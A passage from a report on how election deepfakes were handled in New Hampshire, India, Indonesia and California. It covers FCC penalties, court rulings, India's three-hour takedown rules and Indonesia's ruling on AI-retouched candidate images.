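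The FCC probably chose the caller-ID law because it was safer. It raised no question about the landline exemption and avoided the objection that the FCC was applying a legal interpretation it had published after the calls. But the fine doesn't show how the AI ruling would hold up in a contested case. Someone who spreads a cloned voice from a phone number they haven't faked, or without using a phone, faces little risk under the caller-ID law.

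Lingo's case was also about caller ID. The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty against the company for vouching for the calls without proper checks. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to verify its customers more strictly.

Kramer never gave a substantive reply to the proposed fine. The final order gave him thirty days to pay, after which the FCC could refer the debt to the US Justice Department. More than a year later, he was still refusing to pay, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The other penalty did work, against a company with a business to protect.

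### The acquittal and the civil judgment

New Hampshire used old laws to charge Steven Kramer with 13 counts of felony voter suppression and 13 of impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. Each pair of charges related to one voter who had received the call. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) quotes the impersonation statute, which applies to a person who places a call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate". Kramer had neither dialled the numbers nor spoken on the recording, so prosecutors had to argue that he was legally accountable for what others did.

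On 13 June 2025, a Belknap County jury acquitted Kramer of every charge it considered, New Hampshire Public Radio reported in *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer later said the jury considered 22 charges, which leaves four of the original charges unaccounted for. He had admitted arranging the calls, so the jury must have doubted whether what he did met the definitions of the crimes. Jurors did not have to explain their verdict, and reading it as approval of deepfakes would be a stretch.

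The civil case ended differently. The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan group that encourages voting, and three voters had sued in March 2024. In March 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the claims against Voice Broadcasting and Life. *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) held that telling people they might lose their November vote could count as intimidation under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, even though the call hadn't fooled the voters who sued. In the section on telephone law, the judge mentioned the FCC's AI ruling only in a footnote. Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life then settled.

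Kramer never appeared, and on 21 November 2025 the court entered a default judgment against him on all four claims, two under federal law and two under state law. The court awarded each voter $7,500, triple the basic statutory damages, because Kramer had acted knowingly. It also banned him nationwide from sending automated election calls that present someone as saying something they did not say, unless that person has consented. League of Women Voters officials called the result a critical precedent.

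The default judgment is a weak precedent, though, because the court accepted the plaintiffs' factual allegations without anyone disputing them. The magistrate judge, whose report recommended the outcome, also assumed without deciding that private citizens can sue under that part of the Voting Rights Act, a point on which other courts disagree. She explained that the acquittal was no obstacle because the civil claims needed only to be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

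Kramer told a reporter that he would not pay the $22,500 either. The ban on further calls applies only to him, but it may be more useful than the damages because the court can hold him in contempt if he breaks it.

### The rules in place by the 2026 midterms

New Hampshire's legislature passed its own law in 2024, House Bill 1596, which requires a disclosure on deceptive AI-made material about candidates in political advertising. It came too late to apply to Kramer, and the prosecutors and the civil court relied on older statutes. It is unclear whether anyone has enforced the new law.

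The FCC did not adopt its most ambitious proposal before the 2024 election. In May 2024, Rosenworcel proposed requiring political ads on radio and television to disclose AI-generated content. According to the law firm Pillsbury, stations would have had to ask each advertiser whether an ad contained such content. If it did, they could still have run the ad, but they would have had to announce the content on air immediately before or during the ad and record it in their public files. The commissioners voted 3 to 2, along party lines, to put the proposal out for comment.

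Two months earlier, all five commissioners had voted to propose the fine against Kramer, so the disagreement was about new rules for political speech. One of the dissenters, the Republican Brendan Carr, linked the plan to the Democratic National Committee and objected to new controls "at the eleventh hour" (*Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, 2024). The chair of the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, complained that parts of the plan fell under his agency's authority. In October, Neenan (2024) reported in *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election* that Carr expected no rule before the election, and there was none.

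Carr has since become chair of the FCC. In December 2025 he announced that the agency would consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). He is therefore unlikely to finish a rule he voted against. A companion proposal from August 2024 would have required callers to disclose an AI voice at the start of a call. It was closer to what happened in New Hampshire, but Rosenworcel's FCC had not finalized it when it fined Kramer.

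The FCC's February 2024 ruling is the strongest candidate for a lasting rule because it was binding and was in force at the general election nine months later. There is less evidence that anybody applied it. The telephone-law claim against Kramer succeeded, but his message would have broken the 1991 law even without the ruling because it was a recording. The ruling also became weaker in June 2025, when the US Supreme Court decided in McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson that trial courts need not accept the FCC's interpretation of that law. Judges can still agree with the FCC about cloned voices, and probably would, but defendants can now dispute its interpretation. It is unclear whether anyone invoked the ruling over an AI-voiced call in the 2026 midterms.

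## India, 2023 to 2026: from advisories to a three-hour takedown rule

Indian officials, unlike those in New Hampshire, have mostly dealt with videos that stayed online for days or weeks, and they have responded mainly by setting takedown deadlines. Their first response was to a video unrelated to an election.

### The Mandanna video and the first advisories

In autumn 2023, a clip appeared to show the film actor Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift. Someone had used AI to put her face on a video of Zara Patel, a British-Indian influencer. Delhi Police later said that a 24-year-old man who ran a Mandanna fan page had posted the fake on Instagram on 13 October to gain followers. It drew little attention until early November, when it spread on X and one copy passed two million views. The journalist Abhishek Kumar traced it to Patel's video on 5 November.

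On 7 November, two days after Kumar's post and 25 days after the fan page's, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent the large social media companies an advisory. The ministry reminded them of the Information Technology Rules of 2021 (the IT Rules), India's main regulations for online platforms, and asked them to remove reported deepfakes within 36 hours. Police arrested the man on 20 January 2024, 99 days after he posted the clip.

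The advisory added nothing to the law. A platform that ignored it risked only losing its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what its users post, and it already faced that risk under the 2021 rules. Later that month the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, met the platforms and promised deepfake regulations within weeks, but the ministry did not publish its first draft until 23 months later.

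Campaigns had meanwhile started to use the technology. On 30 November 2023, while the southern state of Telangana was voting, a Congress party account on X posted a seven-second AI-made clip in which K. T. Rama Rao, a leader of the state's governing party, seemed to ask people to vote for Congress. The clip drew more than 500,000 views. Congress does not appear to have faced any penalty, although the ministry had sent its advisory only 23 days earlier.

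The ministry went much further in an advisory on 1 March 2024, seven weeks before the general election. It asked platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were under-tested or unreliable. It also asked them to ensure that their AI tools did not threaten the integrity of the electoral process, to label synthetic media, and to report back within 15 days. The immediate trigger was an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Start-ups and investors objected, and on 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission and reporting requirements but kept the labelling requirement. The ministry could impose and drop the permission requirement within a fortnight because an advisory needs no consultation or vote.

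### Faked and doctored clips in the 2024 general election

India voted in seven phases between 19 April and 1 June 2024. Shortly before the first phase, two videos appeared in which the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh seemed to criticise Modi and endorse Congress. Both videos combined real footage with an AI clone of the actor's voice. Khan's footage came from an old television promotion, and Singh's came from an interview in Varanasi in which he praised Modi. Khan's spokesperson disowned the Khan clip on 16 April and went to the police. Singh's side later filed a complaint.

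A Reuters review found that the two clips had passed half a million views in about a week, mostly from a single post. Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson with 16,000 followers on X, shared the Singh clip on 17 April, and by 20 April it had 438,000 views. X had labelled it as manipulated media but left it up. Paul told Reuters she had thought the man in it was a lookalike. The post was still public on the first day of voting and disappeared on 21 April, after Reuters had asked Congress about it.

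The clip that drew the heaviest response was a cheapfake, a video altered with ordinary editing rather than AI, though some politicians called it a deepfake. In a 2023 speech in Telangana, Amit Shah, the home minister, had promised to end a quota for Muslims in the state. Somebody cut the recording so that he seemed to promise to end the quotas in government jobs and education for lower castes and tribal groups, which tens of millions of voters rely on.

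Congress accounts were spreading the Shah clip by 27 April. Delhi Police opened a case on 28 April, police in Assam made an arrest on 29 April, and by 5 May officers in several states had arrested at least nine people, six of them from Congress's social media teams. X blocked access in India to the account of the party's Jharkhand branch. Police relied on existing offences such as forgery and promoting enmity between groups.

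No comparable wave of arrests followed the actors' clips, even though they used the technology the ministry had been warning about. This was probably partly because a lie about caste quotas was more dangerous than a film star's endorsement, and partly because Delhi Police report to the home ministry, which Shah runs. If so, how the fake was made had little to do with how quickly the state reacted.

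### The Election Commission's advisories

On 2 May 2024, the Delhi High Court gave the Election Commission of India, which runs national and state elections, until 6 May to decide on a lawyers' group's request for action against deepfakes. On 6 May, the commission issued an advisory to political parties. Parties were not to publish deepfakes, and they had to take down any on their accounts within three hours of learning about them. They also had to warn whoever in the party was responsible, and report unlawful material and fake accounts to the platforms.

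The advisory came a day before the third of seven phases, when just over a third of the seats had already voted. It applied to parties and not to platforms, so it did not cover clips posted by anonymous accounts. That gap mattered less in 2024 than it might seem, because party workers had spread both the Singh clip and the Shah clip. Enforcement was the bigger weakness. The Commission polices campaigns mainly through the Model Code of Conduct, which parties have agreed to follow but which has no statutory force. The Commission can reprimand a party, but this has little effect on a party whose clip has already been viewed half a million times.

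In January 2025, before the Delhi state election, the Commission asked parties to label AI-made campaign material as AI-generated, digitally enhanced or synthetic. That September, the Bihar branch of Congress posted an AI-made video in which Modi's late mother scolds him in a dream. The Patna High Court ordered its removal a week after it appeared, even though the party had labelled it as AI-generated.

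The Commission issued a more detailed advisory on 24 October 2025, ahead of the Bihar election. It kept the three-hour limit and added that labels had to cover at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip, and that parties had to keep records of who had made the material. The 10% figure came from draft regulations that MeitY had published two days earlier.

### From the draft to the binding rules

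The ministry's October 2025 draft mainly concerned labeling. It would have required services for making synthetic media to label everything produced with them, and large platforms to ensure that nothing synthetic was posted without a declaration or a label. The ministry published the final amendments on 10 February 2026.

The final text dropped the 10% requirement. It calls for a "clear and prominent" label and sets no minimum size, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), a page on a government information portal. The ministry's own guidance, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* (2026), uses the same words. Manifest Media's *Government of India tightens IT rules, slashes social media takedown time* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the ministry had relaxed its earlier proposal. Several later accounts still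 describe the 10% label as law, perhaps because the Commission had put the same number in its Bihar advisory.

On 21 April 2026 the ministry proposed that labels stay visible throughout a video (Chronicle India, *Centre Moots Stricter Rules for AI-Generated Content in Draft IT Rules*, 2026). A label that appears for only the first two seconds is easy to miss or cut out, so duration probably matters more than size.

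While it loosened the labels, the ministry tightened the deadlines:

| What starts the clock | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or reasoned government order | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Most other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

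The three-hour limit has had the most attention, but the two-hour limit may be more useful to a candidate because it covers impersonation and starts with a complaint instead of an official order. In the invented case from the first section, the candidate's staff complained at 18:00 on Friday, so the platform would have had to remove the clip by 20:00, 16 hours earlier than it did. The clip would still have been public for 24 hours. The Mandanna video would have stayed up for its first three weeks under either limit, since nobody had complained.

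A platform that misses a deadline can lose its safe harbour. The new rules also require platforms to use technical measures to block some kinds of synthetic media outright. MeitY's guidance says these include deceptive impersonations that show people saying things they never said, and fabricated recordings of events such as riots or election violence. Large platforms must ask each uploader whether the material is synthetic and check the answer before publishing.

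The definition of synthetic media covers realistic audio or video that is "artificially or algorithmically created, generated, modified or altered using a computer resource", whether or not AI was used. Routine edits such as cropping, compression and subtitling are exempt. The doctored Shah speech would probably count, since somebody altered it on a computer and it looked real. Most laws on AI-made media would not cover such a clip.

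The ministry had consulted on the labels but not on the deadlines. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that the October draft did not include the cuts in deadlines to two and three hours, and that companies had only ten days to prepare. The ministry also seems to have drafted the rules in haste. Six days after they took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected passages that cited the code of criminal procedure instead of the penal code.

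The ministry did not explain why it chose three hours, but the Election Commission had been using that limit since May 2024. An industry source quoted in ThePrint's *3 hrs to take down content* (2026) called it "doable" because platforms already met similar deadlines when the Commission ordered removals during elections. A temporary election practice seems to have become the year-round standard for all unlawful content. The binding rule came 28 months after the fan page's post in October 2023.

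### Enforcement in the 2026 state elections

The rules had been in force for 23 days when the Election Commission of India announced elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and West Bengal on 15 March 2026. In its press note of 19 April, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), the Commission said it had directed that misleading or unlawful AI-made content "be acted upon within 3 hours" of platforms learning about it. The Commission's three-hour limit in 2024 had applied to parties, but the new one also covered platforms. It started when somebody notified them, a looser trigger than the court or government order that the IT Rules require.

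The Commission also reported that officials had identified and acted on more than 11,000 posts and links since 15 March, or about 310 a day. That total included police cases, clarifications and rebuttals as well as removals, and the Commission did not give a breakdown. News outlets reported the whole total as removals, as in Telangana Today's *11,000 posts removed as ECI flags AI-generated election content* (2026).

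It also did not say how many of the posts were AI-made. The total covers posts that broke the Model Code, posts that might disturb public order, and false stories about the voting process, all of which people can produce without AI. The figure is also provisional because, according to ThePrint's *Assembly polls* (2026), Assam, Kerala and Puducherry had voted by then, but Tamil Nadu and West Bengal had not.

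The only count of AI-made posts is second-hand and covers one state, Assam. *The Ballot in the Machine* (2026), from the newsletter The Observation Post, relays a report in The Federal on an audit by a group that documents digital rights abuses. The audit traced 432 AI-made posts with 45.4 million views to 273 coordinated accounts, and counted 31 deepfakes of the opposition leader Gaurav Gogoi. The newsletter's figures need some caution because, like some other accounts, it wrongly describes the 10% label as law. If they are roughly right, the average post drew about 105,000 views, close to the total for the Slovak vote-buying clip, though most of the posts are little known outside Assam.

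Those are posts that the auditors found, and it is unclear how many the authorities acted on. The newsletter also describes people re-uploading removed clips with small changes to get past automatic matching, after which officials had to assess them again. Because the three-hour limit applies to each copy separately, a fake can stay online for longer than that.

Even so, officials probably did use the binding rules. The Commission said that state officers appointed under the Information Technology Act, the law behind the IT Rules, carried out the monitoring and action, and platforms have three hours to comply with removal orders from such officers. No published order or penalty from these elections confirms that a particular deepfake was removed under these rules, or how long removal took.

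The Commission does publish a speed figure for complaints about any breach of the Model Code. Citizens filed 323,099 of these through its cVIGIL app between 15 March and 19 April, and officials resolved 96% within 100 minutes. A complaint can be as simple as an illegal poster, which an inspector can judge on sight. AFP's fact-checker in Slovakia needed six hours to decide whether a voice was fake.

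Political advertisements on television go through a slower check before they air. In Tamil Nadu, parties had to apply for approval at least three days before broadcast, and unrecognised parties at least seven, Deccan Chronicle reported. Ordinary social media posts do not need prior approval.

### The free-speech objections and the government's reply

Critics mostly accept that deepfakes do harm. *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026), by SFLC.in, a digital rights group of lawyers, welcomes the exemption for good-faith edits and the separation of lawful from unlawful synthetic media. The group objects to the short deadlines, which leave no time for human review, and to a provision that may require platforms to reveal a user's identity to a complainant without a set procedure. The Internet Freedom Foundation, another digital rights group, objected that the ministry had added sweeping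 prohibitions that were not in the draft, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026).

The deadlines also apply to far more than deepfakes. Kahaan Mehta of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, told ThePrint that nothing in the text limits the three-hour rule to synthetic media. Platforms have the same three hours to act on an order against a genuine video or a written post. Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, a non-profit, expects companies to comply at once even in doubtful cases, because they risk liability if they refuse and face almost no consequences for removing a lawful post.

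Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official, defended the three-hour deadline in an interview with ThePrint. He argued that a reputation cannot recover if a fake stays up for 36 hours, citing the sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on X. When critics called the deadline unworkable, he replied that removal could be instant, since platforms already take down copyrighted cricket clips within minutes and without a complaint.

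The copyright comparison doesn't work well because copyright systems match an upload against a file that the owner has supplied, and no such file exists for defamation or a threat to public order. But Singh is probably right that the deadline is feasible, because an order already identifies the post and the platform doesn't have to search for it. ThePrint's industry source described the process as clicking the link in the government's email and taking the post down. This is quick, but it means that nobody outside the government has considered whether the order was lawful.

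The dispute is over who sends the orders and who can check them. Since 15 November 2025 an order to a platform has had to give reasons and come from a senior official, which for the police means a deputy inspector-general or above. On its Digital India site, the government presented this amendment as making removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable". Human Rights Watch (2026) criticises it for formalising Sahyog, a home ministry portal through which many agencies and state governments can send takedown notices with few safeguards.

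Live Law reported that the comedian Kunal Kamra, who is challenging the system in court, claims ordinary policemen now order removals. The rank requirement should prevent this, but the government discloses so little about the orders that it is hard to tell whether it does. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026), an investigation for the news site Newslaundry, describes users whose posts vanished from Meta's services and X with little explanation or legal recourse.

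### The challenges in court

Legal challenges to the takedown system remain unresolved. X sued, arguing that the system bypassed the safeguards in Shreya Singhal, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on online speech. The Karnataka High Court rejected its case on 24 September 2025, and the judge called regulating social media "the need of the hour", according to South First. X appealed. Kamra and the senior lawyer Haresh Jagtiani brought similar cases in the Bombay High Court.

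On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court put those cases on hold, along with an appeal by Digipub, an association of digital publishers. The government had asked the Supreme Court to take over all four, according to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*, which reviewed the petition. The court paused the challenges, as the Hindustan Times headline *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026) states, but the takedown system kept operating. On 11 September the Bombay High Court adjourned its two cases without setting a new date (Benwal, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*, 2026). The delay favours the government, since the three-hour rule stays in use while no court has ruled on it.

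The government argues that India needs a single ruling because two high courts have read Shreya Singhal in opposite ways. The Karnataka court relied on it to uphold the takedown orders, while the Bombay court relied on it to strike down a 2023 amendment that would have let a government fact-check unit declare statements about the government false. The Tech Trace replies that the courts were looking at different provisions, one about what users may not post and the other about how platforms remove it. The objection seems fair, though a single ruling would still help platforms that operate in every state.

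The Supreme Court's rulings on the fact-check unit suggest that the courts might not simply defer to the government. *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023*, from the Supreme Court Observer, reports that the Court stopped the government from setting up the unit in March 2024, a few weeks before the general election, and two years later refused to suspend the Bombay judgment against it. That scheme let the government judge claims about itself. The takedown orders are less blatant, but they also let officials act against their critics without asking a judge first.

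On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed giving its advisories legal weight, in a further draft on "strengthening intermediary compliance with clarifications, advisories and directions". MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) set a 14 April deadline for comments. The ministry called the changes clarificatory and procedural. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies and civil society groups, disputes that and warns of wider censorship in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether the ministry has adopted the draft. Under such a rule, a platform could have lost its safe harbour for not following an advisory like the one of 1 March 2024 in the two weeks before the ministry withdrew it.

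India's next general election is due in 2029, so no national vote has yet tested whether the rules last. Seven states, including Uttar Pradesh and Punjab, vote between February and December 2027. Nanjappa (2026) reports in *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* that intelligence officials already expect AI-made videos of leading politicians in these states. Unless the Supreme Court or the ministry changes the rule before then, platforms will have three hours to obey each takedown order.

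## Indonesia, 2024: a dead president's endorsement and a late court ruling

Indonesia elected a president, a national parliament and regional assemblies on 14 February 2024. The campaign was the first in Indonesia in which parties used generative AI on a large scale. A political party made the campaign's best-known deepfake, and a senior party official posted it under his own name.

### The Suharto video

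Suharto, an army general, came to power amid mass killings in the mid-1960s, ruled for 32 years until 1998 and died in 2008. In a three-minute video, an AI copy of his face and voice introduces itself as former president Suharto, then asks people to vote for the parliamentary candidates of Golkar, the party that had backed his rule. BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* reports that Golkar made the video and that its deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted it on Instagram and X.

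*Spread of deepfakes in Indonesia highlights need for effective regulation* (Baharudin, 2024) dates the X post to 7 January, 38 days before the vote, while *Countenancing Disinformation* (2024), an article on AI and historical memory, dates it to 8 January. The post had 4.2 million views and 1,200 comments within five days. CNN's Heather Chen later reported more than 4.7 million views on X and found that the video had spread to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. On those figures, about nine-tenths of the views on X came in the first five days. The total on X was over thirty times the recorded views of the Slovak vote-buying clip, but Indonesia has about 205 million registered voters, so the Slovak clip probably reached a larger share of its electorate.

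Aksa did not hide that the video was AI-made, and said it was meant to remind people how important their votes were. The Conversation's *Deepfakes and disinformation swirl ahead of Indonesian election* (2024) describes it as fairly easy to debunk, which is reasonable because its subject had been dead for almost 16 years.

### The fakes that nobody signed

In late January a video appeared with audio of what seemed to be Surya Paloh, chairman of the NasDem party, scolding Anies Baswedan, the presidential candidate his party supported. APSN (2024), a site that covers Indonesian news, reports that the voice complained about Anies's poll numbers and debate performance. People often call this clip the Anies audio, although the scolding voice seemed to be Paloh's.

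The Paloh clip worked much like the one in Slovakia. It sounded like a private conversation, so listeners had no obvious way to rule it out, and the invented content was embarrassing but believable. But it came out at least two weeks before the vote, and the campaign ran until 10 February, so Anies's side had far more time to answer it than Michal Šimečka had. It is unclear how quickly they answered, or whether any platform removed the clip.

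In a similar fake phone call, Megawati Sukarnoputri, leader of the Indonesian Democratic Party of Struggle, appeared to harshly reprimand the candidate Ganjar Pranowo. Mafindo, an Indonesian fact-checking group, exposed the fake on its website, according to a Voice of America transcript published by USAGM (2024), the agency that oversees US international broadcasting. Another fake altered a speech that President Joko Widodo gave in English in the United States in 2015 so that he appeared to speak Mandarin. That video disappeared almost immediately, but APSN reports that copies spread on messaging services, where critics used them to portray him as pro-China.

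Some of the unlabelled clips flattered their subjects. Astro Awani, a Malaysian broadcaster, carried a report that TikTok videos of Anies and of Prabowo Subianto, the eventual winner, speaking fluent Arabic were AI-made and had no label. Neither man speaks fluent Arabic, and the videos were apparently meant to appeal to Muslim voters. Candidates have little reason to complain about fakes like these, so a system that relies on the people depicted to report them will probably miss them.

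It is uncertain how much any of these clips changed people's minds. Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024), who studied the campaign's deepfakes for a research institute in Singapore, found early evidence that voters were selective about which deepfakes they saw and believed. If so, the Paloh recording probably did more to confirm doubts about Anies than to create them.

### Prabowo's cartoon

Prabowo, a former general long accused of human rights abuses, openly campaigned with an AI-generated cartoon of himself. Its chubby cheeks and friendly expression fitted his supporters' nickname for him, "gemoy", slang for cute or cuddly.

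The cartoon is not a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for real footage of Prabowo. The complaint against it is that it gave voters a misleading impression of him. Campaigns have always tried to do that, but Indonesian law eventually addressed this kind of image.

### What officials did before the vote

BenarNews reports that after the Suharto video, democracy activists called on the General Elections Commission (KPU), which runs elections and writes the detailed campaign rules, to regulate AI in campaigning. The KPU does not appear to have done so in the five weeks before the vote. Bawaslu, the separate agency that supervises elections and handles violations, does not appear to have penalised Aksa or Golkar.

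Regulators had few rules to apply. The Election Law of 2017 defines campaigning as persuading voters by offering a vision, a mission, a programme or a "self-image", but it did not mention AI or limit how candidates could alter that image. The communications ministry had issued a circular on AI in December 2023, but it was ethical guidance with no penalties, so it had no more force than India's early advisories. Even a law on deceptive AI content might not have covered the Suharto video, since Golkar was openly campaigning for itself.

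The platforms' response to the Suharto video is unclear. The post's view count on X kept rising after the first five days, so X evidently left it up beyond then.

| Event | Date | Days from the Suharto video |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer files a petition on AI-altered campaign material | 27 November 2023 | 41 before |
| Campaign period opens | 28 November 2023 | 40 before |
| Court receives the revised petition | 3 January 2024 | 4 before |
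| Aksa posts the Suharto video on X | 7 January 2024 | 0 |
| Government, KPU and Bawaslu answer the petition | 6 February 2024 | 30 after |
| General election | 14 February 2024 | 38 after |
| Regional elections | 27 November 2024 | 325 after |
| Constitutional Court rules | 2 January 2025 | 361 after |

The statements of 6 February are the closest thing to a dated official response before the vote, but they answered a court case that began before the video existed. The government told the Constitutional Court that campaign rules were a policy choice for the government and parliament, and that judges could review them only if lawmakers had acted arbitrarily or exceeded their powers. Parliament's statement had the same date but reached the Court on 1 November, almost nine months later, and the judges disregarded it.

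### Why the video did not cause the case

The petitioner was Gugum Ridho Putra, a constitutional and election lawyer who sued as an ordinary voter. The full judgment of Indonesia's Constitutional Court, *Putusan Nomor 166/PUU-XXI/2023*, records that he filed the day before the campaign opened. By the time Aksa posted the video, the Court already had his revised petition. At a hearing on the revisions on 22 January, Gugum was still challenging the same articles of the law, as listed in the Court's *Advocate Revise Petition on Election Contestants’ Personal Images* (2024).

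AI was only the third of his complaints. The first was that the law let presidents, ministers and governors campaign for their relatives, which mattered because Widodo's son Gibran was Prabowo's running mate. The second was that the law did not ban vote-buying by people outside the official campaigns. On AI, he argued that retouched posters, voices and videos would leave voters unable to tell what a candidate was really like. He cited American news coverage of AI in the coming US election, the philosopher Jean Baudrillard's writing on simulated reality, and a 1987 study by Shawn Rosenberg and Patrick McCafferty. As the judgment summarises the petition, no Indonesian deepfake prompted that part of it.

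The video could still have influenced the judges, who ruled almost a year after it appeared. But their reasoning on this point is about candidates' photographs and does not mention Suharto.

### What the Court decided

Gugum had asked the Court to ban digitally manipulated or AI-made photos, voices and videos of candidates, or at least to require a clearly readable label on them. On 2 January 2025 the Court granted a small part of the request. According to its *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023*, the Election Law's term "self-image" is valid for photos and images only if it means "original and most recent" pictures that have not been excessively edited or manipulated with AI. Lawyers call this a finding of conditional unconstitutionality, in which judges fix the meaning of a statute without changing its words.

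The judges reasoned that some candidates had used pictures that no longer matched their appearance, and that such pictures could change how people voted. According to *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'* (Indonesia's Constitutional Court, 2025), excessive manipulation was incompatible with free, honest and fair elections. The Court refused to add a rule on voices and video to the article on campaign material because that would have meant writing new law, but it suggested that parliament consider the idea when it revised the Election Law.

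The ruling would therefore not have covered the two deepfakes that people remember. It applies to pictures of election participants, and Suharto was not one. The Paloh clip was a voice recording, and whoever made it may have had no connection to any campaign. Gugum had also asked the Court to include other kinds of digital manipulation, but the ruling names only AI. Heavy retouching by hand would break the rule only if officials decided that the result was no longer an "original" photo.

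Prabowo's cartoon is the only item from 2024 that the ruling might cover. *Pakar nilai penting putusan MK yang atur pelarangan kampanye dengan AI*, an article by the state news agency Antara, quotes an expert who thinks "gemoy" images may disappear from campaigns. The expert worries that voters with little commitment to politics choose candidates by their appearance, which AI makes easy to improve. It is plausible but not certain that the ruling covers such images, because the Court objected to pictures that pass for a true likeness, and a cartoon does not.

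Gugum had also asked one judge, Anwar Usman, to step aside because he was Widodo's brother-in-law. The case took so long that Widodo left office before the Court ruled, so it held that the objection no longer mattered.

### Whether a label is enough

One of the two experts who testified for Gugum proposed labels as a middle way that would let candidates use AI but tell voters they had. He pointed to a 2019 analysis of 20 experiments on fact-checking, which found that corrections make people's beliefs more accurate, but only weakly. He also cited Indonesia's advertising code, which allows exaggeration as obvious as a caricature but prohibits visual manipulation that misrepresents the product. That distinction seems more useful than the Court's, because it depends on whether people are likely to be fooled.

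On that test, there is a good case that openly synthetic campaigning is legitimate speech. A party that dresses an actor as a dead leader is not lying about who is speaking, and Golkar's video was not very different. It was clear without forensic analysis that Suharto had not recorded it. Gugum acknowledged that limits on candidates' images affect their freedom of expression, but argued that voters' rights justified them. The Court relied on free expression when it refused to stop officials campaigning for relatives, but did not weigh it in its reasoning on candidates' pictures.

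The argument against the video is that disclosing the use of AI did not solve every problem. *Countenancing Disinformation* warns that AI versions of historical figures can reshape collective memory. Anyone under about 25 in 2024 was born after Suharto fell, and the video showed them a stern but reassuring face asking for their vote without explaining how he ruled. Suharto, unlike a living politician, could not object. Copies on other platforms may also lack the explanation in the original post.

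The evidence that flattering images mislead voters is less specific to AI than Gugum suggested. In the 1987 study, Rosenberg and McCafferty showed people ordinary photographs of the same candidates with different expressions and camera angles. The choice of photograph changed which candidate people preferred, including among 104 Californian students tested in the last week of the 1984 US campaign. If the harm is changing voters' impressions, a good photographer can cause it without AI, and a ban on AI retouching would leave most of the problem in place.

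A label therefore seems enough for a cartoon or a deepfake of a dead president, as long as it stays on the copies. Labelling would do little about the Paloh recording, because people who make a fake to deceive will not label it. The Court's rule has no exception for labelled pictures and does not cover unlabelled voice recordings, which is close to the opposite of what was needed in the 2024 campaign.

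### Since the ruling

The ruling was binding as soon as the Court issued it, but it came 36 days after the regional elections of November 2024. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to regional elections. The Court mentions elections for governors and mayors in its reasoning, but its verdict interprets the 2017 law, and a separate statute governs regional elections.

The verdict also sets no penalty. "Self-image" appears in the law's list of definitions, so officials would probably need a KPU regulation stating what counts as excessive, who checks the pictures, and what happens to a candidate who breaks the rule. It is unclear whether the KPU has written such a regulation, whether parliament has dealt with AI in its revision of the Election Law, or whether anyone has used the ruling against a candidate. *Transformation of Electoral Campaigns*, an article in the KPU's journal, lists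 limited regulation, low digital literacy, and the risk of manipulated information among the problems with AI campaigning.

The next general election is due in 2029, so it is too early to call the ruling a lasting rule.

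## California and other US states, 2024 to 2026: laws passed, then struck down or tested

The best-known American court fight over election deepfakes involved a video that, like Golkar's Suharto video, was open about being synthetic. On 26 July 2024, five days after President Biden ended his campaign for re-election, the satirist Christopher Kohls posted a mock advertisement for Vice President Kamala Harris on X, YouTube and the video site Rumble. An AI copy of her voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet". Kohls had included the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk, who owns X, reposted the video the same day without that word, and it drew more than 100 million views, according to plaintiffs who later joined Kohls in court.

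Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that the video "should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. On 17 September he signed three bills and announced that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal", as quoted in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026).

| Event | Date | Days from the Harris video |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly member introduces AB 2655 | 14 February 2024 | 163 before |
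| Kohls posts the video and Musk reposts it | 26 July 2024 | 0 |
| Newsom signs AB 2655, AB 2839 and AB 2355 | 17 September 2024 | 53 |
| Judge blocks AB 2839 | 2 October 2024 | 68 |
| General election | 5 November 2024 | 102 |
| AB 2655 and AB 2355 take effect | 1 January 2025 | 159 |
| Judge rules against AB 2655 | 5 August 2025 | 375 |
| Judge rules against AB 2839 | 29 August 2025 | 399 |
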